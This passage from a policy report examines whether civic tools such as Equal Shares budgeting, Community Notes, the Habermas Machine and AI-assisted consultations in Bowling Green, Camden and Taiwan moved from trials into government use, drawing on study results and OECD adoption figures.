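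Unlike any of the Colorado votes, the count in Aarau decided where the money went, but a single binding round is still level 1. The method can also leave a mayor having to explain to a popular project's supporters why it lost to projects with fewer votes. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024) applied the method to past elections and found that it often drops one of the four most popular projects that the usual rule would have funded.

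### Did it help to fit an existing programme?

Equal Shares requires a city to change one step of a familiar process. Residents can vote much as before, and the city already has the money, the proposals and some way of checking who may vote. Fake voters also do less damage than under quadratic funding, because their influence grows in proportion to their number rather than to its square. A hundred of them in Aarau would have controlled about 5% of the budget. Quadratic funding also requires a new matching fund, a system for taking donations and strong defences against fraud, and it lets the size of private gifts influence how public money is spent.

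This matches the US letter trials, where changes to existing messages lasted far more often than new messages. Colorado's vote also fits the pattern, since it replaced an earlier poll and lasted longer than the one-off votes in Nashville and Brazil. But the Harlem vote was also part of an existing participatory budgeting programme, and there is no sign that anyone repeated it after the council member who commissioned it left office. Aarau, on the other hand, had never run a participatory budget before and borrowed an established procedure from other cities.

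Whether the voters are residents or legislators may matter as much as the kind of programme. Residents normally vote in secret, so a city can publish only the totals. Legislators have to answer for their votes, and that requirement ended the Colorado experiment.

Quadratic funding could fit New York City's programme for matching campaign donations quite closely. When Buterin and colleagues wrote their paper, the city was matching small gifts to election candidates at six to one, up to $175, and they proposed replacing such fixed ratios with their formula. The city already had the public money and the donors, so only the calculation would have changed. But politicians would have decided whether to change it, and their own campaigns depended on the result.

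## Crowdsourced fact-checking: adopted by platforms before governments

Crowdsourced fact-checking has spread much further than quadratic funding, which has had few users outside the crypto world. It began as a pilot with a few thousand volunteers in 2021, and several of the largest social media platforms have since adopted it. Of the five tools, it has the strongest case for having grown out of a successful trial. But the adopters were companies, and the company that ran the trial also had the power to adopt the tool.

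### How the software chooses notes

Volunteers on X rate one another's corrections, called notes, as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The first version of the system showed a note if 84% of its ratings were "helpful". Under that rule, whichever political side had more volunteers could decide which notes appeared.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method that replaced it. The software treats an unhelpful rating as 0 and a helpful one as 1, and models each rating as a sum of four parts:

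predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + (fᵤ × fₙ)

- μ is the overall average.
- iᵤ is the rater's leniency, or how readily that person calls notes helpful.
- iₙ is the note's helpfulness.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if the two lean the same way and negative if they lean opposite ways.

The software finds the viewpoint and helpfulness scores that best fit all the ratings, so people who usually rate alike end up with similar viewpoint scores. It has no separate data on anyone's politics. In the 2022 version, a note appeared if its helpfulness score was at least 0.40.

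Suppose the overall average is 0.3 and every rater's leniency is 0. Left-wing raters have a viewpoint of 1 and right-wing raters −1. Ninety left-wing raters call note A helpful, and ten right-wing raters call it unhelpful. Eighty percent of raters on each side call note B helpful.

| Note | Left's average rating | Right's average rating | Share "helpful" | Helpfulness (iₙ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
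| A | 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 + (1 × 0.5) = 1 | 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0 | 90% | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 + 0 + 0.5 + (1 × 0) = 0.8 | 0.3 + 0 + 0.5 + (−1 × 0) = 0.8 | 80% | 0.5 |

The new rule shows B and hides A, the reverse of the old rule. The real calculation also penalises large values, five times as heavily for helpfulness as for viewpoint. It therefore uses viewpoint to explain as much of the ratings as possible before helpfulness, so a note needs support from a varied set of raters to score well.

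This is a form of bridging, like the ranking in Polis, but it places people along a continuous line, so no one has to decide how many opinion groups there are. X still used the same kind of model in April 2026, when Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) criticised it in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* for giving all raters equal influence after accounting for ideology.

### From Birdwatch to Meta and TikTok

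Twitter opened the Birdwatch pilot on 25 January 2021 to US users with a verified phone number and no recent rule violations. In the first 45 weeks, 2,558 people wrote 15,368 notes, which only people in the pilot normally saw.

The company's researchers used this material to compare eight ways of ranking notes. In December 2021, they showed misleading tweets to a sample of ordinary users, some with a note and some without. Notes chosen by the new method made people 41% less likely to agree with the tweet, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. Republicans in particular found the new method's choices more helpful. In a second survey in April 2022, the effect was smaller, at 26%, perhaps because the survey included notes with lower scores.

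Twitter then tested the notes in normal use by showing them to some randomly chosen users and hiding them from others. Those who saw a note on a post were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet it. Later in 2022, Twitter made helpful notes visible to all users in the United States. Elon Musk bought the company that October and kept the programme under the name Community Notes.

Few government pilots are as good as Twitter's experiments, which were randomised and took place where the company would use the tool, while the design was still open to change. Premise 1 of the track-record-first argument, that a small trial can show whether the tool works in its real setting, was clearly true here. The researchers worked for Twitter, but the company also published its code and data, so outsiders could compile their own track record for the tool.

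In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that Facebook, Instagram and Threads would replace outside fact-checkers in the United States with a similar system. Meta began testing it in March. TikTok started its version, Footnotes, that July and said 80,000 users had qualified to contribute, according to a public comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), which Meta set up to review its content decisions. YouTube has also adopted the approach.

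### What a note does to a false post

In *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed 40,074 posts from March to June 2023, each with at least one proposed note. A note appeared on 6,753 of them (16.9%). The researchers compared each of these with a group of posts whose proposed notes never appeared, weighted to match its views, likes, replies and reposts before the note appeared.

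After a note appeared, a post gained 45.7% fewer reposts and 14.0% fewer views than its comparison. Over the post's whole life, the reductions were only 11.4% and 5.7%. The repost figures imply that about three-quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note arrived. Posts whose notes failed might differ from posts whose notes succeeded, but when the researchers treated each note as if it had arrived an hour early, they found no effect during that hour, which suggests the comparisons were fair.

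Estimates of the effect of notes vary. Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post (cited in Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (August 2026) suggests that users don't learn much from being corrected.

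Volunteers' notes can be very accurate. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) cites a study in which medical professionals checked 205 notes about COVID-19 and found 97% of them accurate. Notes may be less accurate on subjects where experts agree less.

Volunteers also depend on professional fact-checkers. Miller, Baxter and colleagues describe research showing that a note about a claim already documented as misleading is twice as likely to cite a fact-checking source as any other kind of source. If platforms stop paying fact-checkers, volunteers may have fewer articles to cite.

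### Why most notes never appear

DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that 88% of all notes on X carried the label "needs more ratings" in October 2026, a share that had been fairly stable for three years. Miller, Baxter and colleagues report that 54% of notes with this label have fewer than 10 ratings, effectively the minimum for a note to appear. The rest have enough ratings, but the raters don't agree enough.

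More volunteers could solve the first problem, but the second comes from bridging itself and is worst for claims that matter in elections. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) gives an example from the Los Angeles mayoral election. An influencer posted a screenshot of a news agency's website while it was updating its vote count, and others, including Musk, spread it as evidence of fraud. The agency, the state's governor and law enforcement officials disputed the claim. People and AI systems both proposed notes, but none appeared.

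Wojcik and colleagues warned in 2022 that the system might be "effective at discerning quality notes on trivial topics". *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites a simulation in which the algorithm suppressed a substantial share of helpful notes, and small coordinated groups could manipulate which notes appeared. The think tank Demos found that notes were largely invisible during the 2024 British riots, according to VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation*.

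Coverage is lower still on Meta's platforms. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) looked up posts that the news agency AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. Notes appeared on 20.5% of the posts on X but only 3.0% of those on Instagram. Volunteers are not doing the same job as professional fact-checkers, though they may be correcting other false claims.

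### AI takes over the writing

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), whose authors include X staff, proposed letting AI systems write notes alongside people, with only people rating them. X admitted its first AI writer on 2 September 2025.

In an early field test reported in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), raters found a smaller share of AI-written notes than human-written ones helpful (13% against 18%), but also a smaller share unhelpful (1% against 4%). The AI system tended to submit its notes later, so they received fewer ratings, which may have lowered both of its figures.

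In June 2026, X's own system, the Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes that raters found helpful while using only 22% of all ratings. It picks posts that users have questioned and predicts which are likely to earn a helpful note. Two versions of Grok, X's language model, search for evidence and write drafts, and other models reject the weak ones. Once a note is up for rating, the system checks its ratings every minute and deletes the note if it seems likely to fail.

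X trained one of the two writing models on what people had previously found helpful. Raters' approval is a reasonable guide to quality but doesn't guarantee accuracy. Miller, Baxter and colleagues judge the system by ratings, speed and views, so their results can't show whether its notes are as accurate as the earlier COVID-19 notes.

X operates the Community Writer through six accounts, which by September wrote 55% of all helpful notes. People still decide which notes appear, but DiResta argues that by writing so many of them, X has taken back much of the power it had given its users. Outside developers can also run AI writers, but they have to pay for access to posts and models that X's engineers can use for free.

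AI notes appear to have partly replaced human ones, judging by figures from Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who describe them as an addition. The daily number of helpful notes grew by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. So for every 100 helpful notes people wrote per day before, there were about 186 in September 2026, of which X's accounts wrote roughly 102. That leaves 84 for people and everyone else's bots, so human output fell by at least 16%. The two figures behind this estimate cover slightly different weeks, and people may have stopped writing notes where a good one already existed. But it would be a problem if volunteers also lost interest in rating notes, since no note can appear without their ratings.

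Meta's programme has many volunteers but few published notes. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, reports that 1.4 million contributors had produced just over 50,000 notes in a year and a half, or one for every 28 contributors. More than 200 million Americans saw a note in July 2026. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, found that about a quarter of the notes in the month before the November midterm elections concerned US politics. Some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had not allowed its fact-checkers to flag. Many others gave opinions or needless context.

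### Why did Meta switch?

One explanation is that Meta acted on the evidence. Miller, Baxter and colleagues say that research showing the notes were accurate and effective led to "transformational effects on social media", including the changes at Meta. By January 2025, Twitter's randomised test had been public for over two years, and independent studies of accuracy and spread had appeared in 2024. Meta also copied the most distinctive part of the design, the requirement that a note have support from people who have disagreed in the past.

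The other explanation is political. Zuckerberg announced the decision about two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Republicans had long accused fact-checkers of bias, and Mantzarlis calls the decision a "sop to the Trump administration". Volunteers are also cheaper than paid fact-checkers, though Meta could easily have afforded both.

The way Meta made the change fits the political explanation better. The company announced the end of fact-checking before it had tested the replacement on its own platforms. It didn't consult the Oversight Board first, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant' risks*. A company persuaded by research on false posts might also have kept the strongest parts of its old system. Under that system, a "false" rating reduced a post's reach and software copied the label to matching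 posts, but a note does neither.

That difference could greatly reduce the number of labelled posts. In 2025, Meta put fact-checking labels on 49 million pieces of content in the European Union, or about 135,000 a day, compared with about 240 notes a day in the United States. Yet Meta says notes now cover twice as many US posts per day as fact-checking did. This is hard to reconcile with the European figures unless the old American programme was far smaller or Meta leaves copies out of its count. Outsiders can't check the claim because Meta's public dashboard links to only about 40 recent notes.

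X's record with Community Notes probably influenced Meta's choice of replacement more than its decision to drop fact-checkers. Without Community Notes, Zuckerberg might have ended the programme without replacing it. A track record can therefore matter even when it doesn't start a change, because it makes one option easy to adopt when someone powerful wants a change for other reasons.

Meta is being more careful abroad. In September 2026, it began a test in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries. People there can sign up, but no notes will appear publicly, and fact-checking continues. Meta says on its *Community Notes* page that it will consider a full launch, and a move away from fact-checkers, once it is confident that the product works well. Mündges objects that Meta has not said what result would make it keep the fact-checkers. It is doubtful that this test meets the stricter definition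 of a trial, which requires that the decision still be open.

### Governments as regulators and sources

No government is known to run a system like Community Notes, so the tool has not reached any level on the adoption scale. Governments have mostly dealt with it as regulators.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission supervises platforms that about 10% of the EU's population visits each month, as Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act*. These platforms must assess the risks they create and take measures to reduce them. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission applied this requirement to scam adverts and said the measures must be proportionate, reasonable and effective. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

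The Act neither requires nor forbids crowdsourced notes. When the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, it said it would examine how effective Community Notes was in the EU. Two years later it fined X €120 million over other matters, such as X's paid verification badges. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026. A platform that wanted to rely on notes in Europe would therefore have to persuade a regulator that they work. That may be one reason Meta chose Latin America for its first expansion, though a shared language is a simpler explanation.

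Governments also affect these systems because they publish facts the systems need. Many state and local election websites block automated visitors, so DiResta's AI writer could not use what officials had published there until a journalist or fact-checker repeated it. Officials could fix this without adopting a new tool.

### Cofacts and the state in Taiwan

Taiwan's Cofacts is a crowdsourced fact-checking system that doesn't belong to a platform. It began as a project of g0v, the community of volunteer programmers behind vTaiwan. Someone who receives a suspicious message on LINE, the country's most popular messaging app, can forward it to the Cofacts chatbot. If volunteers have already checked the message, the chatbot returns their answers from a shared database; otherwise, the message is added to their list to check.

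*Crowd-sourced fact-checking fights misinformation in Taiwan* (Waldron, 2023) describes a Cornell University study which found that Cofacts often answered faster than professional fact-checkers and covered a different range of issues. When both checked the same claims, their ratings largely agreed.

Unlike vTaiwan, Cofacts doesn't need a ministry, because its users come to it directly. According to Rights CoLab, individuals can donate to it through a foundation. The government works with LINE and professional fact-checkers to address false information, but Cofacts has no known official role.

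Crowdsourced fact-checking may be better off without government adoption. Many rumours are about the government, and people who distrust officials would have little reason to believe a correction from a state-run service. Officials can also be punished for correcting rumours. In 2020, the US cybersecurity agency ran a website that answered false claims about the election, and DiResta says that is why Trump fired the agency's director. The case for government adoption is stronger for prediction markets and consultations, because they are meant to inform decisions that only a government can make.

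### One owner or many

Twitter could move from a pilot to a national release in under two years because the same company ran the trial, owned the platform and measured the results. The notes fitted into an app people already used, and releasing them required no new law or outside contract. Zuckerberg could then change the rules for three platforms with one announcement.

A public body usually needs more people to agree than a company does before it can adopt a tool. A city that wants to use an online consultation in its planning decisions may need approval from the council, the planning department, the lawyers and the people who control the budget, any of whom can stop it. A court can also intervene, as one did over Colorado's secret ballots. Rapid adoption by companies is therefore a poor guide to how soon governments would follow, even if the evidence were equally good.

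The closest public equivalent to a platform owner is an official who controls both the trial and the decision it feeds into, like the council members who began participatory budgeting in New York. Supporters of a new tool could look for more officials in that position. But one person can also change a programme that took only one person to start. X did not need its volunteers' consent before its own accounts began to write most of the notes, and Meta has no obligation to keep its programme if the political climate changes. Public bodies are slower to adopt a tool because many people have to agree, but they can sometimes protect it better because repealing a rule usually takes many people's agreement too.

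## AI-enabled tools that governments have already tried

Several of the older tools needed more time than people gave them. Members of Austria's climate assembly had less than four hours for the results of five Polis conversations, and US cities dropped successful new letters because nobody set up a routine for sending them. Language models can now read, sort and draft at very little cost, so AI versions of these tools might do better. They have already made it much cheaper to consult thousands of people, but it is less clear that officials do more with the answers.

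### What AI does in these tools, and how it fails

The simplest job for these tools is summarising. AI helped the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, deal with more than 4,000 long responses about a bitterly disputed land-use question. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) thinks a city government could not previously have handled that many.

A summary can lose the comments that a consultation is supposed to bring out. If 10,000 people comment on a transport plan and 200 of them worry about its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood, the software may file those 200 comments under "community impact" and drop the detail. The summary would still be faithful to 98% of the comments, so a general test of accuracy could easily miss the error. Weinberg adds that AI summaries tend to make people sound more united than they are. When comments arrive in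 several languages, the summary often adopts the framing of the majority's language. One remedy is to show participants how the software classified their comments and let them object.

AI can also draft statements that opposed groups might accept, but these statements risk being vague, like the Uber consultation's call for "a fair regulatory regime".

An AI interviewer can ask thousands of people follow-up questions at once, which would be impractical for human interviewers. But the way it phrases questions can influence people's answers, and some people won't talk to it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of ways to scale up deliberation, warns that some groups are much less willing than others to accept AI mediation. If those groups don't take part, even a perfect summary of the interviews will misrepresent the public.

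An AI system can answer hundreds of narrow forecasting questions without a paid crowd. A fair test of its accuracy has to use events that haven't happened yet, because its training data may include the outcomes of past events. In 2017, IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, began testing combinations of human and machine forecasts in its Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Cheaper forecasts would not have kept the agencies' earlier prediction market going, because it lacked senior officials who wanted the answers. But faster forecasts might help with the complaint that the market's questions were irrelevant, since an official could ask about a decision she faces and have a forecast before the meeting about it.

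### The Habermas Machine

The best experimental evidence on drafting comes from Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system they named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. A total of 5,734 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments. A round lasted about 15 minutes:

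1. Each member of a small group, usually of five, privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a set of possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, judging by that person's opinion.
4. The software holds an election using the predicted rankings. The group sees the leading drafts, ranks them itself and writes criticisms of the winner.
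5. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the group ranks those.

The election in step 4 compares drafts in pairs so that similar ones don't split the vote. Suppose three of five members prefer any of three nearly identical drafts to a fourth, but each has a different favourite, while the other two members prefer the fourth. If only first choices counted, the fourth draft would win with two votes, against one for each of the others. Compared in pairs, it loses to each of them by three to two. The researchers tested the system with parts removed and found that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity.

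To compare the system with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

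The discussions brought people's views closer together. The researchers measured the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question. A group of five that splits three to two has a gap of 20 percentage points, and if one more person joins the majority, the gap becomes 60. AI mediation widened the average gap by about eight points, which is equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth group. People who only read one another's opinions showed no such change. However, views also converged in the rounds where a human mediator beat the AI, so the benefit may come from having a mediator of any kind. If so, the AI's main advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds.

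People with minority opinions made up 29% of the participants in divided groups, and the weight their opinions received in the first statements matched that share. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 36%.

In April and May 2023, the researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. Over three one-hour sessions, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The researchers checked whether slanted statements had caused the shifts and found no evidence that they had, but a minister who relied on such a result would have to convince its opponents of this too. The assembly heard no expert witnesses, and the system doesn't check facts, so it can write a popular statement based on a mistake that participants share.

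All this is good evidence that the system works among strangers with nothing at stake, but it isn't enough to support Premise 1 of the track-record-first argument. In a real planning dispute, a developer's supporters could write their opinions and criticisms to shift the statement in their favor. Because the system gives extra weight to dissent after the first draft, it might reward them for overstating their objections. The experiments also had at most five people per discussion. The researchers expect the method to work for hundreds but did not test this.

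Some critics object to the aim of reaching agreement. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* argues that the design overrates agreement and reduces political participation to writing and rating text in private. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a related objection from the scholar Volpe, who points out that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. The researchers answer that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. This is a reasonable defence of the statements, but it does little to address the concerns of people who value arguing face to face.

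Most of what has followed is more research. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) still treats use in public decisions as something to prepare for. It calls for principles of fairness to be built into the design and for tools that keep checking whether the mediator follows them. The original system ran on Chinchilla, a language model now several generations old, so a current version would very probably write better statements. But as *Habermolt* (2026) points out, AI speeds up the mediator without reducing the work for participants, who still have to read, write and come back. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, much like the delegates in Forethought's design for automated negotiation. This would save people time but raise the question of whether the representatives accurately express their views.

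### Bowling Green's million votes

The best-documented government case is in Warren County, Kentucky, which includes the city of Bowling Green. Doug Gorman took office in 2023 as judge executive, the county's elected head. Forecasts suggested that the county would grow from about 150,000 people to 233,000 by 2050. According to the county's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), more than 40 local leaders met in the summer of 2023 to imagine the area at twice its size, and about 100 later formed eight groups on subjects such as housing and public health.

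To reach more people, the county worked with a local consultancy (InnoEngine), the non-profit that develops Polis, and Google's technology unit Jigsaw. From 14 February to 17 March 2025, people could use a website to say what they wanted to see in the area over the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people posted 3,940 ideas and cast over a million votes on them through Polis, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*, a case study written with AI assistance for a network of public servants. Jigsaw's Sensemaker, which runs on Google's Gemini models, then sorted the ideas into 12 topics and about 70 subtopics and wrote a public report.

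The turnout of 8,000 was impressive, at about 5% of the county's population. The usual description, one in ten Bowling Green residents, slightly overstates it because the site was open to the whole county. Gorman told PBS that an ordinary town hall meeting on such topics draws 23 people, 20 of them unhappy. Participants voted on an average of roughly 125 ideas each, or 3% of the total, so nobody had an overview of the discussion until the software produced one.

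More than half the ideas won agreement from at least 80% of those who voted on them. Polis conversations usually show a lot of agreement, so this may reflect the format as much as opinion in Bowling Green. Residents also agreed more readily on aims than on means. Most wanted more affordable housing, for instance, but they were divided over rent regulation and over taxes to fund the housing, which are the choices a council has to make.

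The published results mostly measure time and satisfaction. The project team estimated that Sensemaker saved 28 days of work. Apolitical also reports surveys in which 83% of participants expected a better plan as a result, and 96% of local leaders said the report helped them speak for their community. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* uses the 28-day and 83% figures to promote Google's products. None of the three figures measures whether the summary was accurate or the plan improved.

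The effect of the public's ideas is unclear. Gorman said that riverfront redevelopment had emerged as a clear priority and that the county had asked for federal money on that basis. In April 2026, the county received a plan whose nine priorities include riverfront development, a larger convention centre and a place on the Bourbon Trail. But the eight groups had combined the public's ideas with their own, and the priorities are broad enough that local leaders might have chosen most of them anyway.

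According to Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026), staff and InnoEngine re-sorted all the votes to match the headings of the area's next comprehensive plan, which guides land use, and built an index showing where opinion groups agree and where they don't. The commission expects to finish that plan by the end of 2027. Its next round of public input was to use face-to-face meetings and online surveys, so the county has reused the answers but not yet the tool. This puts it at level 1 on the adoption scale. One of the nine priorities calls for five-year planning cycles with similar public feedback, so the county could still reach level 2 or 3.

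Bowling Green fits poorly with the argument that tools need a track record before governments will try them. It was Jigsaw's first large use of Sensemaker in a live public consultation, so the county can't have been persuaded by a track record. Gorman already had a planning process and needed a way to hear from more people. The project has since given others a track record to draw on. PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide* describes We the People, a national conversation among about 2,500 Americans from every congressional district, which the pollster Scott Rasmussen modelled on the Bowling Green project. Since Rasmussen is a pollster, this isn't an example of government adoption.

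### A British trial with an audience

Waves, a €1 million trial in England, comes closer to what the track-record-first argument recommends. The think tank Demos runs it with several technology companies and two councils, South Staffordshire and London's Camden. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes the first half of the Camden trial. More than 1,200 residents said what would matter most to them if they or a loved one needed care. Then 41 of them, chosen at random to reflect the borough, discussed the subject in three online sessions. Their ideas went back to the wider public for comment before a final round of discussion.

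Demos tested whether small groups could manage without a human facilitator, since the need for facilitators is one of the main limits on the size of a deliberation. For part of each session, software nudged people who hadn't spoken. Between 83% and 93% of participants said they had the chance to share their views. But some groups sat in silence at first, quieter people often stayed quiet, and several participants found 10 to 15 minutes without a facilitator too long. Demos, which had an interest in reporting success, said it was still unclear whether the approach worked.

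New Local, a partner in the project, has gathered 25 other councils to watch the trial and learn from it. Reaching officials elsewhere (premise 2) is therefore part of the trial's plan, which is unusual. Most organisers publish a report and hope that the right officials read it.

### California, Taiwan, Japan and the United Nations

Engaged California began in 2025 with Governor Gavin Newsom's support and drew on Taiwan's experience. The state first used it to ask people affected by that year's Los Angeles fires about rebuilding. Weinberg thinks only AI could sort so many answers in the detail the subject requires. The state then asked its own employees how to make government more efficient, which puts the programme at level 2.

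Taiwan's digital ministry used AI in a more traditional kind of assembly. In March 2024, it texted 200,000 random phone numbers and brought about 450 of the volunteers into small online groups, where software moderated their discussions of fraudulent advertising. That July, the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that makes large platforms verify who is behind an advertisement. This was strikingly fast compared with vTaiwan's record. But the ministry chose the subject, the assembly had a sponsor in Audrey Tang, who was still the minister, and few voters would oppose action against scam adverts. A law might well have passed without the assembly, though perhaps with less confidence about how strict it could be.

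The method came to Japan through an election campaign. Takahiro Anno, a software engineer, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 and used AI to group and map voters' comments, an approach known there as "broad listening". He lost, but Tokyo's government later used broad listening for its long-term strategy. In 2025, Anno won a seat in the upper house of parliament for a new party, Team Mirai. His campaign was in a way a small trial, and it led to official use. It also made him a public figure who could advise the city in person, an advantage that publishing an evaluation does not provide.

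United Nations mediators began holding AI-assisted dialogues in 2020 in Yemen and Libya, where war and the pandemic made it hard to meet ordinary people. They used Remesh, a platform that is also part of Waves. Participants answer open questions and react to one another's answers, and the software estimates how widely people share each view. About 1,000 Libyans joined one dialogue. Mediators can use the results to judge which compromises the public would tolerate, but the armed parties don't have to take them into account. The sample also leaves out people without a phone or a safe place to use one, who may have the most to lose in a war.

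### Saving officials work or giving the public influence

Some of these tools mainly save officials work, and others are meant to give the public more influence. The first kind should be easier to adopt, since it saves officials time without reducing their power.

An in-house AI team in the British government built Consult to sort replies to public consultations into themes, which departments otherwise do by hand or pay contractors to do. In 2025, the government reported that Consult had found nearly the same themes as officials did in more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. It hoped that wider use would save about £20 million a year. The trial used real replies and compared the software with the people who normally did the job, so it is stronger on premise 1 than most trials. However, the team that built Consult also helped to judge it, and agreement on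 the main themes is weak evidence that the software catches an unusual objection that only a handful of people raised.

Departments already sort replies, just as the US cities already sent letters. The cities kept a tested improvement in 67% of those existing letters. Sorting replies also doesn't oblige a minister to act on them.

National figures fit the same pattern. The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) surveyed the organisation's members, mostly rich democracies, about where their governments use AI:

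| Area of government | Countries using AI, 2023 | Countries using AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal processes | 70% | 86% |
| Public services | 67% | 75% |
| Policymaking | 33% | 36% |
| Oversight and accountability | Not measured | 33% |

The share of countries using AI in internal processes rose by 16 percentage points in two years, while the share using it in policymaking rose by three. The comparison is rough, because the survey covered 33 countries the first time and 36 the second, and a country counts if it uses AI anywhere in the area. The figures also compare types of work rather than different uses of the same tool. The OECD attributes the gap to policymaking's higher stakes, more contestable judgements and greater need for good data. Officials' reluctance to share power could also contribute, but the survey didn't measure it.

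The two kinds of tool overlap in practice. A summary of 10,000 comments saves work, but whoever sets its categories also influences what a minister notices. If the software omits the 200 comments about one neighbourhood, that neighbourhood has less influence than it had when an official read every page. But a department that can sort replies in an afternoon may consult people on questions it used to decide alone. Automated summaries could therefore increase or reduce the public's influence, and an evaluation that counts only hours saved won't detect either change.

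Saving time on one step may not speed up the whole process very much. *AI in government* (Lewis 2026) gives the example of US federal pensions, where AI could extract data from scanned retirement files but staff would still have to fetch the paper originals from underground storage in Pennsylvania. In Bowling Green, Sensemaker did its analysis in minutes, but the strategic plan took another 13 months and the comprehensive plan will take until about the end of 2027. The whole period is more than 1,000 days, so the 28 days saved are less than 3% of it. Meetings, drafting and approval take up the rest.

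Lewis still recommends starting with limited pilots in low-risk work, and one Finnish case shows how these can lead to more advanced projects. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* describes how Palkeet, the Finnish government's shared centre for finance and personnel, began by automating simple tasks and moved on to machine learning. Palkeet ran the early projects and owned the later ones. All of them were part of its own administrative work, so the case doesn't show that success with such work prepares a government to let the public make decisions.

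### Few governments measure the results

Only 10 of the 36 countries in the OECD survey (28%) reported any study of the impact, financial or otherwise, of a government use of AI. Half said that evidence of potential savings informed their decisions to adopt AI, so at least eight countries must be relying on evidence they did not produce themselves. This gives some support to the track-record-first argument, because it suggests that governments will act on results from elsewhere. But those results may be no more than vendors' marketing claims, and the OECD questions how robust they are. The answers mostly describe 2023 and 2024, so practice may have improved since, and neither the United States nor Germany took part.

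Many projects also never get beyond the trial. In a European Commission collection of nearly 1,500 government uses of AI, 58% were still planned, in development or being piloted, according to the OECD. A British parliamentary committee found "few examples of successful at-scale adoption" and no systematic way of collecting the lessons of pilots. In a database for Latin America and the Caribbean, 70% of projects were in operation, but the database relies on public information, and governments are less likely to publicise projects that are only planned or on trial. The OECD looked for updates on projects it had described in earlier reports and found few.

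Buyers often cannot fill the gap. Weinberg says that public bodies routinely waive or neglect their right to audit the deliberation software they buy, and that no international standard exists for such tools. Only 11 of the 36 countries told the OECD that they audit AI systems after putting them into use. Most of the available figures on Sensemaker's and Consult's records come from the people who made or commissioned the tools.

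A few inexpensive checks would make these cases much more informative. Organisers could have people summarise a random sample of the comments without seeing the AI's version, then count the minority concerns each summary missed. Officials could write down their intentions before they see the results, as the evidence on the Brussels transport plan made possible. Researchers could test adoption itself by following the Waves network's 25 observing councils for a few years, alongside similar councils that did not observe, to estimate whether watching a trial makes a council more likely to use the method. The comparison would be imperfect, since the 25 were probably keener from the start.

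## Other routes into government: laws, sponsors, crises and in-house capacity

Instead of running a trial, someone with a year and a million dollars to spend on a coordination tool could lobby for a law that requires it, look for a powerful official who wants it, get it ready for the next crisis, or help agencies hire people who can run it. Premise 6 of the track-record-first argument is that none of these would do better than a trial.

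### Laws that compel use

A mandate requires officials to hold the vote or publish the forecast even if they would never have volunteered, and it binds their successors too. When Samotin and colleagues asked how to make crowd forecasting permanent in US intelligence, one insider said, "Unless it's in law, it's too loose." Another expected a mandate to provoke enough resistance to harm the tool in the long run.

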